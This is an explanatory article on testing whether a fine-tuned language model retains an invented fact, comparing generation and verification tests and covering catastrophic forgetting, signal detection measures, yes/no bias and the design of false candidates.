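# Generation and verification as separate tests of whether a fine-tuned language model retains a fact

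## What it means for a fine-tuned model to retain a fact

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, holds its factual knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers can add a fact to a trained model by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on sentences that state the fact. A model may be fine-tuned several times, and each round can disturb what an earlier one added, so developers need a way to check whether a fact is still there.

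There are two simple ways to check whether a fine-tuned model retains a fact. A generation test asks for the answer without showing it ("What cures X?"). A verification test shows a proposed answer, called the candidate, and asks whether it is right. The two tests often give different results, even for the same fact and the same weights. After further training, a model can fail the generation test but pass the verification test. To decide whether the model has lost the fact or has only stopped producing it, one needs to know what each test measures.

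### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A common word may be a single token, while an unfamiliar name takes several. The probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a name made of four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.66.

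Training uses the same predictions. The training program feeds in a sentence and, at each position, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01 and about 0.1 if it was 0.9. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. The model comes to put a high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because many sentences in its training text continue that way, not because anyone entered the fact as a record in a table.

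Fine-tuning applies this procedure to a small, chosen set of sentences. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, used it to teach eight open models 150 invented facts. The models had already trained on 4 to 36 trillion tokens of other text. Estimating how often a real fact occurs in a corpus of that size is nearly impossible, but an invented fact has no earlier occurrences to count. One of the invented facts is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The table gives two of the sentences used to teach this fact and the questions used to test for it.

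| Role | Wording | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentence | A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali. | – |
| Training sentence | Blue Striped Axzazari disease can be cured by taking Hoibalbali. | – |
| Generation question | What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | Hoibalbali |
| Verification question | Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | Yes |
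| Verification question with a foil | Is Hoibalbali the cure for malaria? | No |

A foil is a false candidate, included to catch a model that accepts everything. Here the candidate is still Hoibalbali, but the disease is different, so the candidate is false. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because whether an imaginary drug cures some other imaginary disease has no definite answer.

Each fact appeared in ten paraphrased training sentences, to help the model learn the connection and not just one string of words. The questions never appeared in training, so the model has to answer them using what it learned from statements. Earlier experiments, which Davidson and colleagues cite, found that models fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail questions that give B and ask for A. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the fact was never usable for that question. Retention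 or loss can only be judged against a baseline, a point after fine-tuning at which the model passed the test.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that look like a failure to retain the fact. When the same researchers trained on bare sentences, the models became much worse at following instructions, so they formatted every sentence as a user's chat message. They also asked the models control questions throughout, such as which disease penicillin cures, where the only wrong option came from the invented fact. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its starting value, so later failures on Hoibalbali are unlikely to have come from a general breakdown.

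### Why later training lowers performance on it

Suppose the model now passes both tests, and its developers then fine-tune it on something else. In the experiment, the new material was about 1,000 factual sentences from Wikipedia, unrelated to the invented facts. The training loss covers only these sentences, so it doesn't measure whether the model still knows about Hoibalbali, but training changes the same weights that store that knowledge.

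A little calculus shows when this does harm. Write g(old) for the gradient of the loss on the old sentences, meaning the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and g(new) for the same thing on the new sentences. One plain training step of size η moves the weights by −η × g(new), and to a first approximation the old loss changes by

−η × (g(old) · g(new)).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the old loss falls, so the new material helps. If they are perpendicular, the old fact is unaffected. If they conflict, the old loss rises, and nothing corrects it because the old sentences are no longer in the training data. Thousands of these small steps can add up to a wrong answer. A smaller η slows the process. Davidson and colleagues cut η to a half or a fifth of its earlier value for the later training, and the loss on the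 original sentences still rose.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989, calling it catastrophic interference, and researchers have since put much work into preventing it. One remedy penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Another mixes old examples with the new ones, and for language models as little as one percent of the original training text can help.

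Most of this literature measures forgetting with a single number, usually how often the model still produces the right answer, which is a generation test. But the formula applies to any quantity computed from the weights, including both the probability of writing "Hoibalbali" and the probability of answering "yes" when the question already contains the name. One training step can greatly lower the first probability while barely changing the second.

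### Two readings of a yes

After the later training, the model may answer the generation question with the wrong cure, such as penicillin. It still answers yes when asked whether Hoibalbali is the cure, and no when asked whether Hoibalbali is the cure for malaria. This exchange is an illustration, since Davidson and colleagues published accuracies over many facts, not transcripts for single ones. They found that training on unrelated facts hurt generation more than verification in all eight models.

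On one reading, the model still has the fact. Its weights link the disease to the cure, and later training has only disturbed the path from this particular question to the name. The fact is stored but not accessible, where accessibility depends on the question, since a different wording may bring out the name. If this reading is right, some prompt that does not contain the word Hoibalbali should get the model to write it.

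The other reading is that the model answers yes on the basis of something weaker than the fact. At its simplest, this may be a yes-bias, a tendency to accept any candidate, which the foil is meant to detect. Or the name may merely be familiar from fine-tuning. The malaria question helps here too, because it contains the same name, and a model relying on familiarity alone would accept it there as well.

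A model can answer the malaria question correctly and still have retained only part of what the training sentences taught. Its weights might record that the two names occurred together but not how they are related. Such a model would accept Hoibalbali as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari and reject it as the cure for malaria. But it might also accept Hoibalbali as the cause of Blue Striped Axzazari, and then it would be hard to maintain that it had kept the fact. Another model might retain enough of the cure's name to recognize it but too little to produce it.

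The two readings can each be true of different facts in the same model, so we cannot use an average over 150 facts to choose between them.

### The same split in human memory

Psychologists have worked on this problem for a century. They call the counterpart of a generation test recall and the counterpart of a verification test recognition. In *The Conditions of Retention* (1922), C. W. Luh tested people's memory of learned material by several methods and found that the forgetting curves differed with the method.

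In the best-known study outside the laboratory, *Fifty years of memory for names and faces* (Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger, 1975) tested 392 high school graduates on names and portraits from their yearbooks, between two weeks and 57 years after graduation. People identified and matched names and faces with about 90% accuracy for at least 15 years. Their ability to recall names unaided declined by 60% over 48 years. These figures do not give the size of the gap between the two abilities, because the 90% is a level of accuracy and the 60% is a drop from a starting point. Bahrick and colleagues' explanation for the decline in recall concerns access to the names. They connected it with people forgetting what their relationship to a classmate had been, which had helped them retrieve the name.

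Recognition also declines over time. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope tested 373 former students of a cognitive psychology course and found that both recall and recognition of researchers' names declined faster than memory for concepts.

*An ecological study of professors' memory for student names and faces* found that professors' recall of students' names fell very sharply after one semester, while their recognition of the names remained perfect. It concluded that the stored names could not have weakened and that the professors had lost access to them. This conclusion is sound for the names themselves, but a professor who recognizes a name as a former student's may still have lost the link between that name and a face. Similarly, a language model might treat "Hoibalbali" as a familiar word without connecting it to any disease.

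This vocabulary comes from Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966). Available information is what memory still holds, which corresponds to "stored" here, and accessible information is what a person can retrieve under given conditions. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that a person cannot recall now but may recall later or recognize in a list. Recall also varies between attempts. In a 1967 experiment by Tulving that Koriat describes, people tried to recall the same list three times in succession, and only about 50% of the words were recalled on all three attempts.

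Tulving and Pearlstone used recall rather than recognition to separate what people hold in memory from what they can access. They read lists of words to high school students, naming each category before its word or words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", and then asked the students to recall the words. Half the students got a blank answer sheet, and half got a sheet with the category names on it. Both groups had received the same treatment until then, so they must have held the same information, and any difference in their scores had to come from access. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, the category names raised recall from about 16 words to about 35, a gain of 126%.

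Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing explained little of the advantage students gained from seeing the category names. On one list of 24 words, students with the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than those without, while free association to the categories would have produced only 0.16 correct words.

They avoided recognition tests because recall requires a person to reproduce the whole item, while recognition requires only a decision about an item that the test supplies. Comparisons between the two are therefore, in their words, "only partly relevant" to whether memory holds enough to reproduce the item. By the same argument, a language model's yes to Hoibalbali shows that some information about the fact has survived, but not that enough has survived to produce the name. A hint that gets the model to write the name without being shown it would be better evidence, provided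 the hint does not make the name easy to guess.

Recognition can be harder than recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 students learned 48 pairs of words and then had unlimited time to pick out the second words of the pairs. They sometimes failed to recognize words that they could recall. The two tests give different cues, and the score depends on which cue suits the way the person learned the material.

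In both people and language models, two tests of the same fact can give different answers, and a failure on one does not prove that the fact is gone. This parallel is about measurement and does not show that the mechanisms are the same. Theories of how the brain recalls and recognizes do not carry over to a network that predicts tokens. Tulving and Pearlstone gave every student a second test, this time with category names for all, but left most of the results unanalyzed because the first test might have changed what the students remembered. Language models are easier to study in this respect because asking them a question does not change their weights, so a researcher can run both tests on the same memory.

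## How the two tests are built and scored

A researcher who runs both tests on the same weights must first decide how the model gives its answer and which answers count as correct. These decisions can create or hide a gap between the two scores.

### Scoring a generated answer

In a generation test, the researcher first chooses how the software turns the model's probabilities into words. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so it gives essentially the same answer every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answer can change between attempts. The temperature setting controls this randomness. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and at lower values it favors the most probable tokens more strongly.

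The choice of decoding and scoring rules matters most for a half-forgotten fact. Suppose later training has left the correct answer, Hoibalbali, with a probability of 0.3 and penicillin with 0.4, and each name is a single token. Greedy output gives penicillin every time. Eight samples at temperature 1 will include Hoibalbali at least once in 94% of cases, but more than half of the eight will be Hoibalbali in only about 6%. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They took eight responses to each question at temperature 1 and required more than half of the gradable responses to be right.

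A program can score the generation test by comparing the model's text with a list of accepted answers, but it will miss correct answers that are worded differently. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, checked such a program against human judgment on 1,200 answers to factual questions. The program had a false-match rate of 1.3% but missed 30.1% of the correct answers, mostly because the list of accepted names was incomplete or the model had written too much. These misses lower the generation score but barely affect the verification score, because a program can easily recognize "True" or "False". A strict matcher can therefore produce a gap between the two scores that is unrelated to memory.

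A second language model can grade the responses and accept correct answers that are worded differently. Calderon and colleagues' grader could label a response correct, incorrect, partially correct or impossible to grade. They left responses with the last two labels, under 5% of the total, out of the score.

Invented names make grading easier. Davidson and colleagues use a program that looks for the right name anywhere in the answer, and the accuracies were about the same when they used a Gemini model instead. Their models are also very unlikely to produce the right name by chance. The models' vocabularies have at least 100,000 tokens, so a random string of four tokens would match a given four-token name about once in 10²⁰ tries. When the facts come from existing sources, however, models can answer some questions correctly before any fine-tuning on those facts. In *Towards Mechanistically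 Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), they answered 3.8% to 6.0% correctly at that stage.

Fine-tuning makes one kind of lucky correct answer more likely, because the model has seen the invented names. Davidson and colleagues' 150 facts cover six categories, or about 25 facts each. If a model remembered 25 medical answers but not which question each belonged to, and picked among them at random, it would be right 4% of the time. A researcher can check for this by counting the wrong answers that are correct for other trained facts.

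### Scoring a yes or no

To test verification, Davidson and colleagues show the model a problem and a proposed answer, then ask either whether the answer is correct or whether it is incorrect. The model must respond "True" or "False", and a program compares the response with the label.

They define a utility, or usefulness score, for each test. Generation utility, U_G, is the share of questions for which the model produces the right answer. Verification utility combines U_V(✓), the share of true candidates the model accepts, with U_V(×), the share of false candidates it rejects. If α is the share of false candidates in the test, then

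U_V = (1 − α) × U_V(✓) + α × U_V(×) − max(α, 1 − α).

The first two terms add up to ordinary accuracy. The last term is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. If 80% of the candidates are false, a model that rejects everything has an accuracy of 80% and a corrected utility of zero.

When half the candidates are false, the correction is 0.5. A score of 50% on the verification test is then no evidence of retention, because random guessing would do as well. But 50% on the generation test is strong evidence, because the model wrote the right name for half the facts, and guessing would have got almost none.

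Correcting for guessing can change the result of a comparison, but Davidson and colleagues leave the correction out when they report the generation-verification gap. In their tests of commercial models on real facts, GPT 5.4 scored 0.45 on generation and 0.73 on verification, a gap of 0.28. A model that knew 45% of the facts well enough to pass either test and tossed a coin on the rest would score 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.73, on verification. The same calculation for the largest Gemini 3 model, which scored 0.65 on generation, predicts its actual verification score of 0.83. Guessing alone could therefore produce gaps of this size, although this does not prove that the models were tossing coins, since real errors rarely follow such a simple pattern. A gap is better evidence of a real difference between the tests when verification stays high while generation falls close to zero.

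### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a model accepts 95% of true candidates (its hit rate) and 60% of foils (its false-alarm rate). If the researcher tests only true candidates, the model seems to have retained nearly everything. But its balanced accuracy is only 67.5%, the mean of the 95% of true candidates it accepts and the 40% of foils it rejects.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell true from false from the tendency to say yes. It assumes that each candidate produces some amount of evidence, with true candidates producing more on average, and that the observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. If the evidence for true candidates and for foils follows two normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

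d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the example, d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.64 − 0.25 ≈ 1.39.

A model with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would accept 76% of true candidates and 24% of foils, for a balanced accuracy of 76%. The yes-bias in the example lowers balanced accuracy by more than eight points, although the model separates true candidates from foils equally well. If later training only moves the threshold, balanced accuracy can change while d′ stays the same.

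When the evidence curves have unequal widths, d′ shifts with the threshold, and Cacioli found unequal widths for three models in every condition. That study measured evidence as the probability of answers the models had generated, so verification questions may behave differently. The formula also fails at a hit rate of 100%, which makes z infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the response count and 1 to the question total. A perfect hit rate then gives z ≈ 2.7 with 150 questions and 2.3 with 50, so the highest possible d′ depends on the length of the test.

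*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had completed themselves from pairs they had received. Hit rates were near the 100% ceiling for every model, so the differences in d′ reflected only the false alarms.

Recording only the written answer "True" also discards information. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for the right cure and 0.7 for a foil, it answers "True" to both, and the difference is lost. To recover it, a researcher can read the probabilities of "True" and "False" directly and calculate how often a true candidate outranks a foil. This proportion is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It converts to d′ by the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so a d′ of 1.39 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.84. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured d′ this way when it tested whether models could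 distinguish AI-written from human-written texts, and it reported the threshold separately.

Multiple choice requires a similar ranking and falls between the two tests. The model sees the right answer, as in verification, and has to choose it over the alternatives, as in generation, but there are only a few alternatives. With four options, chance accuracy is 25%. A tendency to say yes doesn't affect the score, but a preference for the first option or the letter A does, so Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options to put the right answer in each position equally often. Multiple-choice scores can also be converted to d′. Cacioli's three models chose correctly among four options 80.4%, 94.5% and 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to d′ values of 1.91, 2.85 and 3.31. A model can reach the right option by eliminating the others, without having retained the fact.

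### Which way models lean

Current models have strong biases on yes/no questions, often towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts to classify, first with two named options and then as yes/no questions. In English, switching to yes/no questions increased the responses on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. When Braun asked the models whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still leaned towards "no". *RBCorr* (2026) also found a moderate bias towards "no" in all the models it tested on yes/no questions. The bias was usually smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

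The direction of the bias varies more in a larger set of models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". They measured bias as each model's accuracy on questions whose right answer was yes minus its accuracy on those whose right answer was no. Fifteen models leaned towards yes and 14 towards no, with values from +0.84 for a small Qwen model to −0.66 for a small Gemma model. Claude Opus 4.7 was at −0.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10. Only nine models scored above 50% on both kinds of question. These tests measured inference with reasoning mostly switched off, so they show that large biases exist, but not how large they would be for a fine-tuned fact.

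Davidson and colleagues ask each verification question in two forms, "correct?" and "incorrect?", to counter a model's preference for one response. The table shows the effect on two models that have retained nothing and one that knows the fact.

| Question | Right response | Knows the fact | Always writes "True" | Believes every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True candidate: correct? | True | True | True | True |
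| True candidate: incorrect? | False | False | True | False |
| Foil: correct? | False | False | True | True |
| Foil: incorrect? | True | True | True | False |
| Score on true candidates only | – | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Score on all four questions | – | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Asking the question in both forms detects a model that always writes "True", but not one that accepts every candidate answer as correct. Such a model answers both forms consistently, so it gets a perfect score unless the test includes foils (incorrect candidates).

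The wording of the second form also affects accuracy. Hasan and colleagues found that models were right 52.3% of the time on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 33.6% of the time with "not correct" or "not valid". Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. One likely reason is that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. "Incorrect" is the safer choice, but it was still harder than "correct", on which the models averaged 69.9%. Some errors on the second form may therefore come from trouble with negation rather than from not knowing the fact.

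A model can be biased even if its results on the two forms are balanced. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes answer combines a verdict, a word and a position among the options. Huang varied these separately for ten leading models on moral dilemmas and measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning favoured the word "no" (−0.70) and the option printed last (−0.21), but had no clear preference between affirming and denying. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased when Huang compared its answers to opposite questions, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when neutral labels replaced yes and no. In an ordinary yes/no test, a bias towards affirming and a bias against the word "yes" can cancel out.

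### Choosing the foils

A false-alarm rate depends on which false candidates the researcher offers. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven models checked claims about court decisions against the full text. GLM-4.7 accepted 1.18% of the claims that a decision contradicted but 9.55% of those that the decision did not contain. Its d′ would therefore be lower if the false candidates were all of the second kind than if they were all of the first.

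For a fine-tuned fact, the main question about a foil is whether it comes from the training set. Suppose the test asks whether an invented name absent from training is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. The model can reject the name because it is unfamiliar. If the foil is instead the trained cure for another invented disease, both names are familiar, and the model has to know which cure goes with which disease. A simple way to build such a test is to use each trained answer twice, once with its own question and once with another fact's question. A model that judges names only by familiarity will accept as many foils as true candidates, and its balanced accuracy will be 50%.

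Davidson and colleagues used a different kind of foil, pairing the invented cure with two real diseases. For each fact, they asked two verification questions about the true pairing, one in each form, and four control questions, one about each foil in each form. In their appendix, they plot the two groups separately and present only the accuracy on the true pairings as the measure of retention.

Accuracy on the controls stayed close to its level before fine-tuning, so the models had not started to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for everything. But a model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria using what it already knew about malaria, without remembering anything about the invented disease, so the controls don't test whether it has kept the pairing. A model might remember Hoibalbali and Blue Striped Axzazari only as two names from the same training, accept them together, and accept another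 trained cure for the same disease just as readily.

Davidson and colleagues used real diseases because imaginary pairs lack a definite answer. This is a real difficulty for cures, since a disease can have more than one. It would not arise for a relation that allows only one answer, such as a person's place of birth, so swapped foils would work there.

The model's own mistakes are another source of foils. If it now answers the generation question with penicillin, the researcher can ask whether penicillin is the cure. Such foils are unusually hard for the model to reject. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after adjustment for its general leniency. These foils show whether a wrong answer has replaced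 the correct one in both tests. They are less suitable for comparing models because each model gets a different test.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used no model-written foils. Its four-option test, which follows a word-production task, offers the right word alongside three foils: one that looks like it, one with an overlapping definition, and a random word of similar length and frequency. The test excludes 25 items for which a grader accepted a foil, because foils must be definitely false.

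### Pairing the results for each fact

Average scores cannot show whether the same facts pass both tests. Suppose two models each produce the right answer for 40 of 100 facts and pass verification on 70. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Passes verification | Fails verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes generation** | Model A: 40; Model B: 10 | Model A: 0; Model B: 30 |
| **Fails generation** | Model A: 30; Model B: 60 | Model A: 30; Model B: 0 |

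Model A can verify every fact it can produce, plus 30 more. Model B can produce 30 facts that it fails to verify, which suggests that its verification answers are unreliable or the prompt is faulty. The gap is 30 points in both cases. If a researcher used different facts for the two tests, the gap itself could arise because one set was easier.

The bottom-left cell holds the facts that fail the generation test but pass the verification test. In a case from *Knowing Without Naming*, Llama-3.1-70B failed to produce the word "taps" in 21 attempts but picked it from a list of options all four times. It produced the word in 20 of 20 attempts when given a correct cue, and never when given a cue for the wrong word.

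Guessing can easily fill this cell with facts the model has lost, because a model that guesses has an even chance of getting a single yes/no question right. A stricter rule is to pass a fact only if the model answers all four questions in the earlier table correctly. Independent coin tosses would then pass one fact in 16, or about nine of 150. The two models in that table that have retained nothing would both fail. For generation, the equivalent rule is to pass a fact only if the model answers correctly in a majority of repeated samples. The researcher also has to start a new conversation for each question, because a candidate answer from an earlier verification question would give away the correct answer.

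### Letting the model reason first

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Davidson and colleagues instruct them to do so in the verification prompt. This makes the two tests more similar. A model asked whether Hoibalbali is the cure can first write down the cure from memory and then compare the names, which makes generation part of the verification test. This works equally well for foils, since a model that recalls the right cure can reject any other.

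A model that cannot produce the name in the generation test usually cannot recall it to check the candidate in the verification test either, so recalling the name first does not explain why facts fail generation and pass verification. But the verification question already contains the candidate, which may prompt the model to recall a link it would not have found otherwise.

Reasoning about the test can also produce a right answer without any memory of the fact. Davidson and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether a set of lottery numbers from August 2002 was incorrect. The model wrote that it had no database to check, but that statements in such prompts were often accurate, so this one was not incorrect. In another case, it concluded that the numbers were probably made up to test for hallucination.

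More reasoning can therefore raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium, the share of true candidates it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of false candidates it accepted also rose, from 46% to 57%. A test without false candidates would have shown a 20-point improvement, while balanced accuracy rose by about four points. The generation score hardly changed, rising from 0.30 to 0.31.

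Turning reasoning on may matter more for generation than raising it from low to medium. Calderon and colleagues found that with reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the source passage that came before the fact and asked it to complete the text or answer a question. They kept reasoning off for this step because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

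The same precaution makes sense for a fine-tuned fact. Running both tests without reasoning keeps the model from writing out an answer before it judges the candidate, and a second run with reasoning shows what the reasoning adds. The probabilities of "True" and "False" are more informative in the run without reasoning, because once a model has written that the candidate matches what it remembers, the probability of "True" will be close to 1 and a poor measure of how strong the original evidence was.

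## How the two scores rise and fall during training

A model that passes the verification test but fails the generation test on a fact may be losing the fact or only beginning to learn it. A single pair of scores does not show which, so Davidson and colleagues tested their eight models repeatedly, first while the models learned the invented facts and then while they trained on something else.

### Learning the facts

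Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 150 facts, which cover medicine, science, politics, religion, society and societal bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked that no invented name appeared in more than one fact, since an overlap could have given the models conflicting information. The eight models are a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Qwen3 (4 and 14 billion). Davidson and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in a model.

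One pass through the 1,500 training sentences is an epoch, and the researchers ran both tests after each one.

In all eight models, verification accuracy rose before generation accuracy. This rise from verification's own starting level is better evidence than a higher verification score in the first epochs, which could come from guessing. Verification rose while generation lagged in nearly every category and model, so one unusually easy group of facts cannot explain the pattern.

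With enough exposure, generation caught up with verification in every model except Phi-4 Mini, the smaller Phi model. Too few weight updates don't seem to explain the exception. Davidson and colleagues tuned the batch size, the number of sentences per update, separately for each model. The smaller Gemma model trained on 32 sentences at a time, or about 47 updates per epoch, while Phi-4 Mini trained on eight at a time, or about 188. Phi-4 Mini's step size was three-fifths as large, but with four times as many updates it still had more opportunity to change per epoch. These differences make it unsafe to compare how many epochs different models needed, but they don't affect the order in which the two scores rose within each model.

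The training loss did not show when either ability appeared. It averages over all the tokens in the training sentences, many of which have little to do with the answer. When a model gets better at predicting "Axzazari" after "Blue Striped", the loss falls, but the model is no closer to naming the cure. A developer who watches only the loss could stop training after the model has learned to verify a fact but before it can generate that fact.

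Davidson and colleagues describe three stages of exposure to a fact. With very little exposure, a model can neither verify nor produce the fact. With more, it can verify the fact but often fails to produce it. With enough, it can do both. On this account, the gap between verification and generation is a temporary stage of learning.

### Training on yes/no questions as well

The models in that experiment learned from statements alone, so verification came first without any practice. Practice might increase its lead. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, trained a model on both generation and verification questions, although the aim was to find out whether a separate classifier could predict which facts the model had seen.

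Suslov created biographies of 2,000 fictional people and fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, on questions about 1,000 of them. Each biography gives a birth year, a city, a street address, the year the person moved in and the name of a housemate. Two-thirds of the 155,844 training questions asked whether every statement in a group was correct, with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers. The rest asked for the information itself. The false statements can differ from the truth by as little as a birth year of 1962 instead of 1961, which makes them harder to reject.

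After each epoch, Suslov tested the model on the same 384 training questions. The table leaves out four that asked for a full biography.

| Epoch | Asked for one to three details per person | Asked for a yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 of 119 (91.6%) | 244 of 261 (93.5%) |
| 2 | 118 of 119 (99.2%) | 258 of 261 (98.9%) |
| 3 | 117 of 119 (98.3%) | 261 of 261 (100%) |
| 4 | 116 of 119 (97.5%) | 260 of 261 (99.6%) |
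| 5 | 119 of 119 (100%) | 261 of 261 (100%) |

The generation and verification scores hardly differed, even after one epoch. A model that knew 87% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest would score 93.5% on the yes/no questions, so after correcting for guessing, verification was not ahead. The generation questions were also hard, since some asked for three details about each of two people and the answer had to match the reference exactly.

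Suslov's experiment does not show that training on yes/no questions removes the gap. Each detail occurs in the answers to about 36 generation questions per epoch, compared with ten sentences per fact in the experiment of Davidson and colleagues. By the first test, Suslov's model may already have passed the stage at which they found a gap. Separating the two explanations would require testing the model several times within the first epoch, or training a second model on the same facts without the yes/no questions, and Suslov did neither. The test also reused questions from training, so the model could have memorized "Yes" as the response to a particular string of words. Because no later training followed, the experiment cannot show whether practice at verifying makes a fact last longer.

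### Forgetting them again

To study forgetting, Davidson and colleagues trained each model until it had learned the facts, then continued on the same sentences for 0, 3, 6 or 12 more epochs. They then switched to the unrelated sentences, which came from T-REx, a collection that links Wikipedia text to the facts stated in it. The two sets of sentences contained similar numbers of tokens.

Generation collapsed. Verification declined slowly and then leveled off, at a floor that was higher in the larger models and after longer initial training.

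Once a model passes both tests on nearly every fact, extra epochs on the same sentences can hardly raise its scores, but they still change how much of the verification score survives later. Two models can therefore have the same scores at the end of fine-tuning and differ in how durable their knowledge is. Making the knowledge more durable takes substantial training, since twelve extra epochs add 120 sentences per fact.

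The effect of model size is less certain because the researchers cut the step size more for some models than for others in this phase. The larger Llama model's step size was only about a quarter of the smaller one's, with the same batch size, and the smaller steps alone could have left it with a higher floor. The two Qwen models are a fairer comparison because they used the same step size and batch size.

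A model that always writes "True" would score 50%, so only the part of the floor above 50% could reflect the fact. Because the foils are weak, it is unclear how much of the fact that part reflects.

Throughout the later training, the researchers also measured the loss on the original sentences. It rose in step with the fall in generation. After generation collapsed, the loss kept rising, but verification stayed comparatively steady. A developer could therefore use the loss on old training sentences as an easily computed warning that a model is about to stop producing its facts, but not to predict whether the model will still recognize them.

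The model learns to verify a fact before it can generate it, and as it forgets the fact, it loses the ability to generate it while it can still verify it.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar drop in generation. After fine-tuning on a specialized subject, a model's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, fell from 65.03% to 43.95%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady or rose slightly. A collapse may also be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts disappeared, came back without any retraining on them, and then declined slowly, so the measured loss depends on when during the later training researchers test the model.

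### An earlier experiment with whole sentences

The difference in durability also appeared in older models, with a different kind of test. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on 600 sentences from blog posts more recent than the models' original training data. Each model was trained on the sentences once, twice or three times.

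Orhan's recognition test compares the model's loss on a studied sentence with its loss on a foil, and counts the trial as correct if the studied sentence has the lower loss. Because the model doesn't answer yes or no, a bias toward yes cannot affect the result. Chance is 50%. In the recall test, the model gets the first half of a sentence and has to complete it. The score measures how much of the full sentence matches, so it is about 0.5 if the model reproduces nothing beyond the prompt and 1 if it reproduces everything.

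After one exposure, almost all the models had very high recognition accuracy, but none came close to perfect recall. After two exposures, the best models, usually the larger ones, recalled ordinary sentences very well, and after three, most models did. Recognition accuracy remained very high when the foil was a paraphrase, and even when it differed from the original sentence by a single word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation".

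For the retention test, Orhan used GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model that had been shown the sentences three times. He trained it on news text for up to 100,000 weight updates. Recall fell steeply within about ten updates and then declined gradually. For ordinary sentences, it was still above chance at the end, and the model still recalled some almost perfectly. For strings of random words or letters, recall had fallen to chance after about ten updates. Recognition declined much less than recall in most comparisons.

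The exceptions show that a recognition score depends heavily on the foils and can fall because the model has learned something about them. When Orhan paired studied strings of random words with new, ordinary sentences, recognition dropped sharply during the news training. The model still easily picked out the studied strings when the foils were other random strings. Training on news had made ordinary sentences more probable, so they were harder to tell apart from the studied strings, but it had not erased the memory of those strings.

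These results support the order that Davidson and colleagues found, using a test that avoids instructions, reasoning and yes/no answers. However, they concern memory for wording. Lower loss on a studied sentence does not show that the model can use the sentence to judge a claim. Completing half a sentence word for word is also harder than naming a cure, since a model that keeps the meaning but changes the phrasing loses points on recall.

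### Facts that deployed models learned from the web

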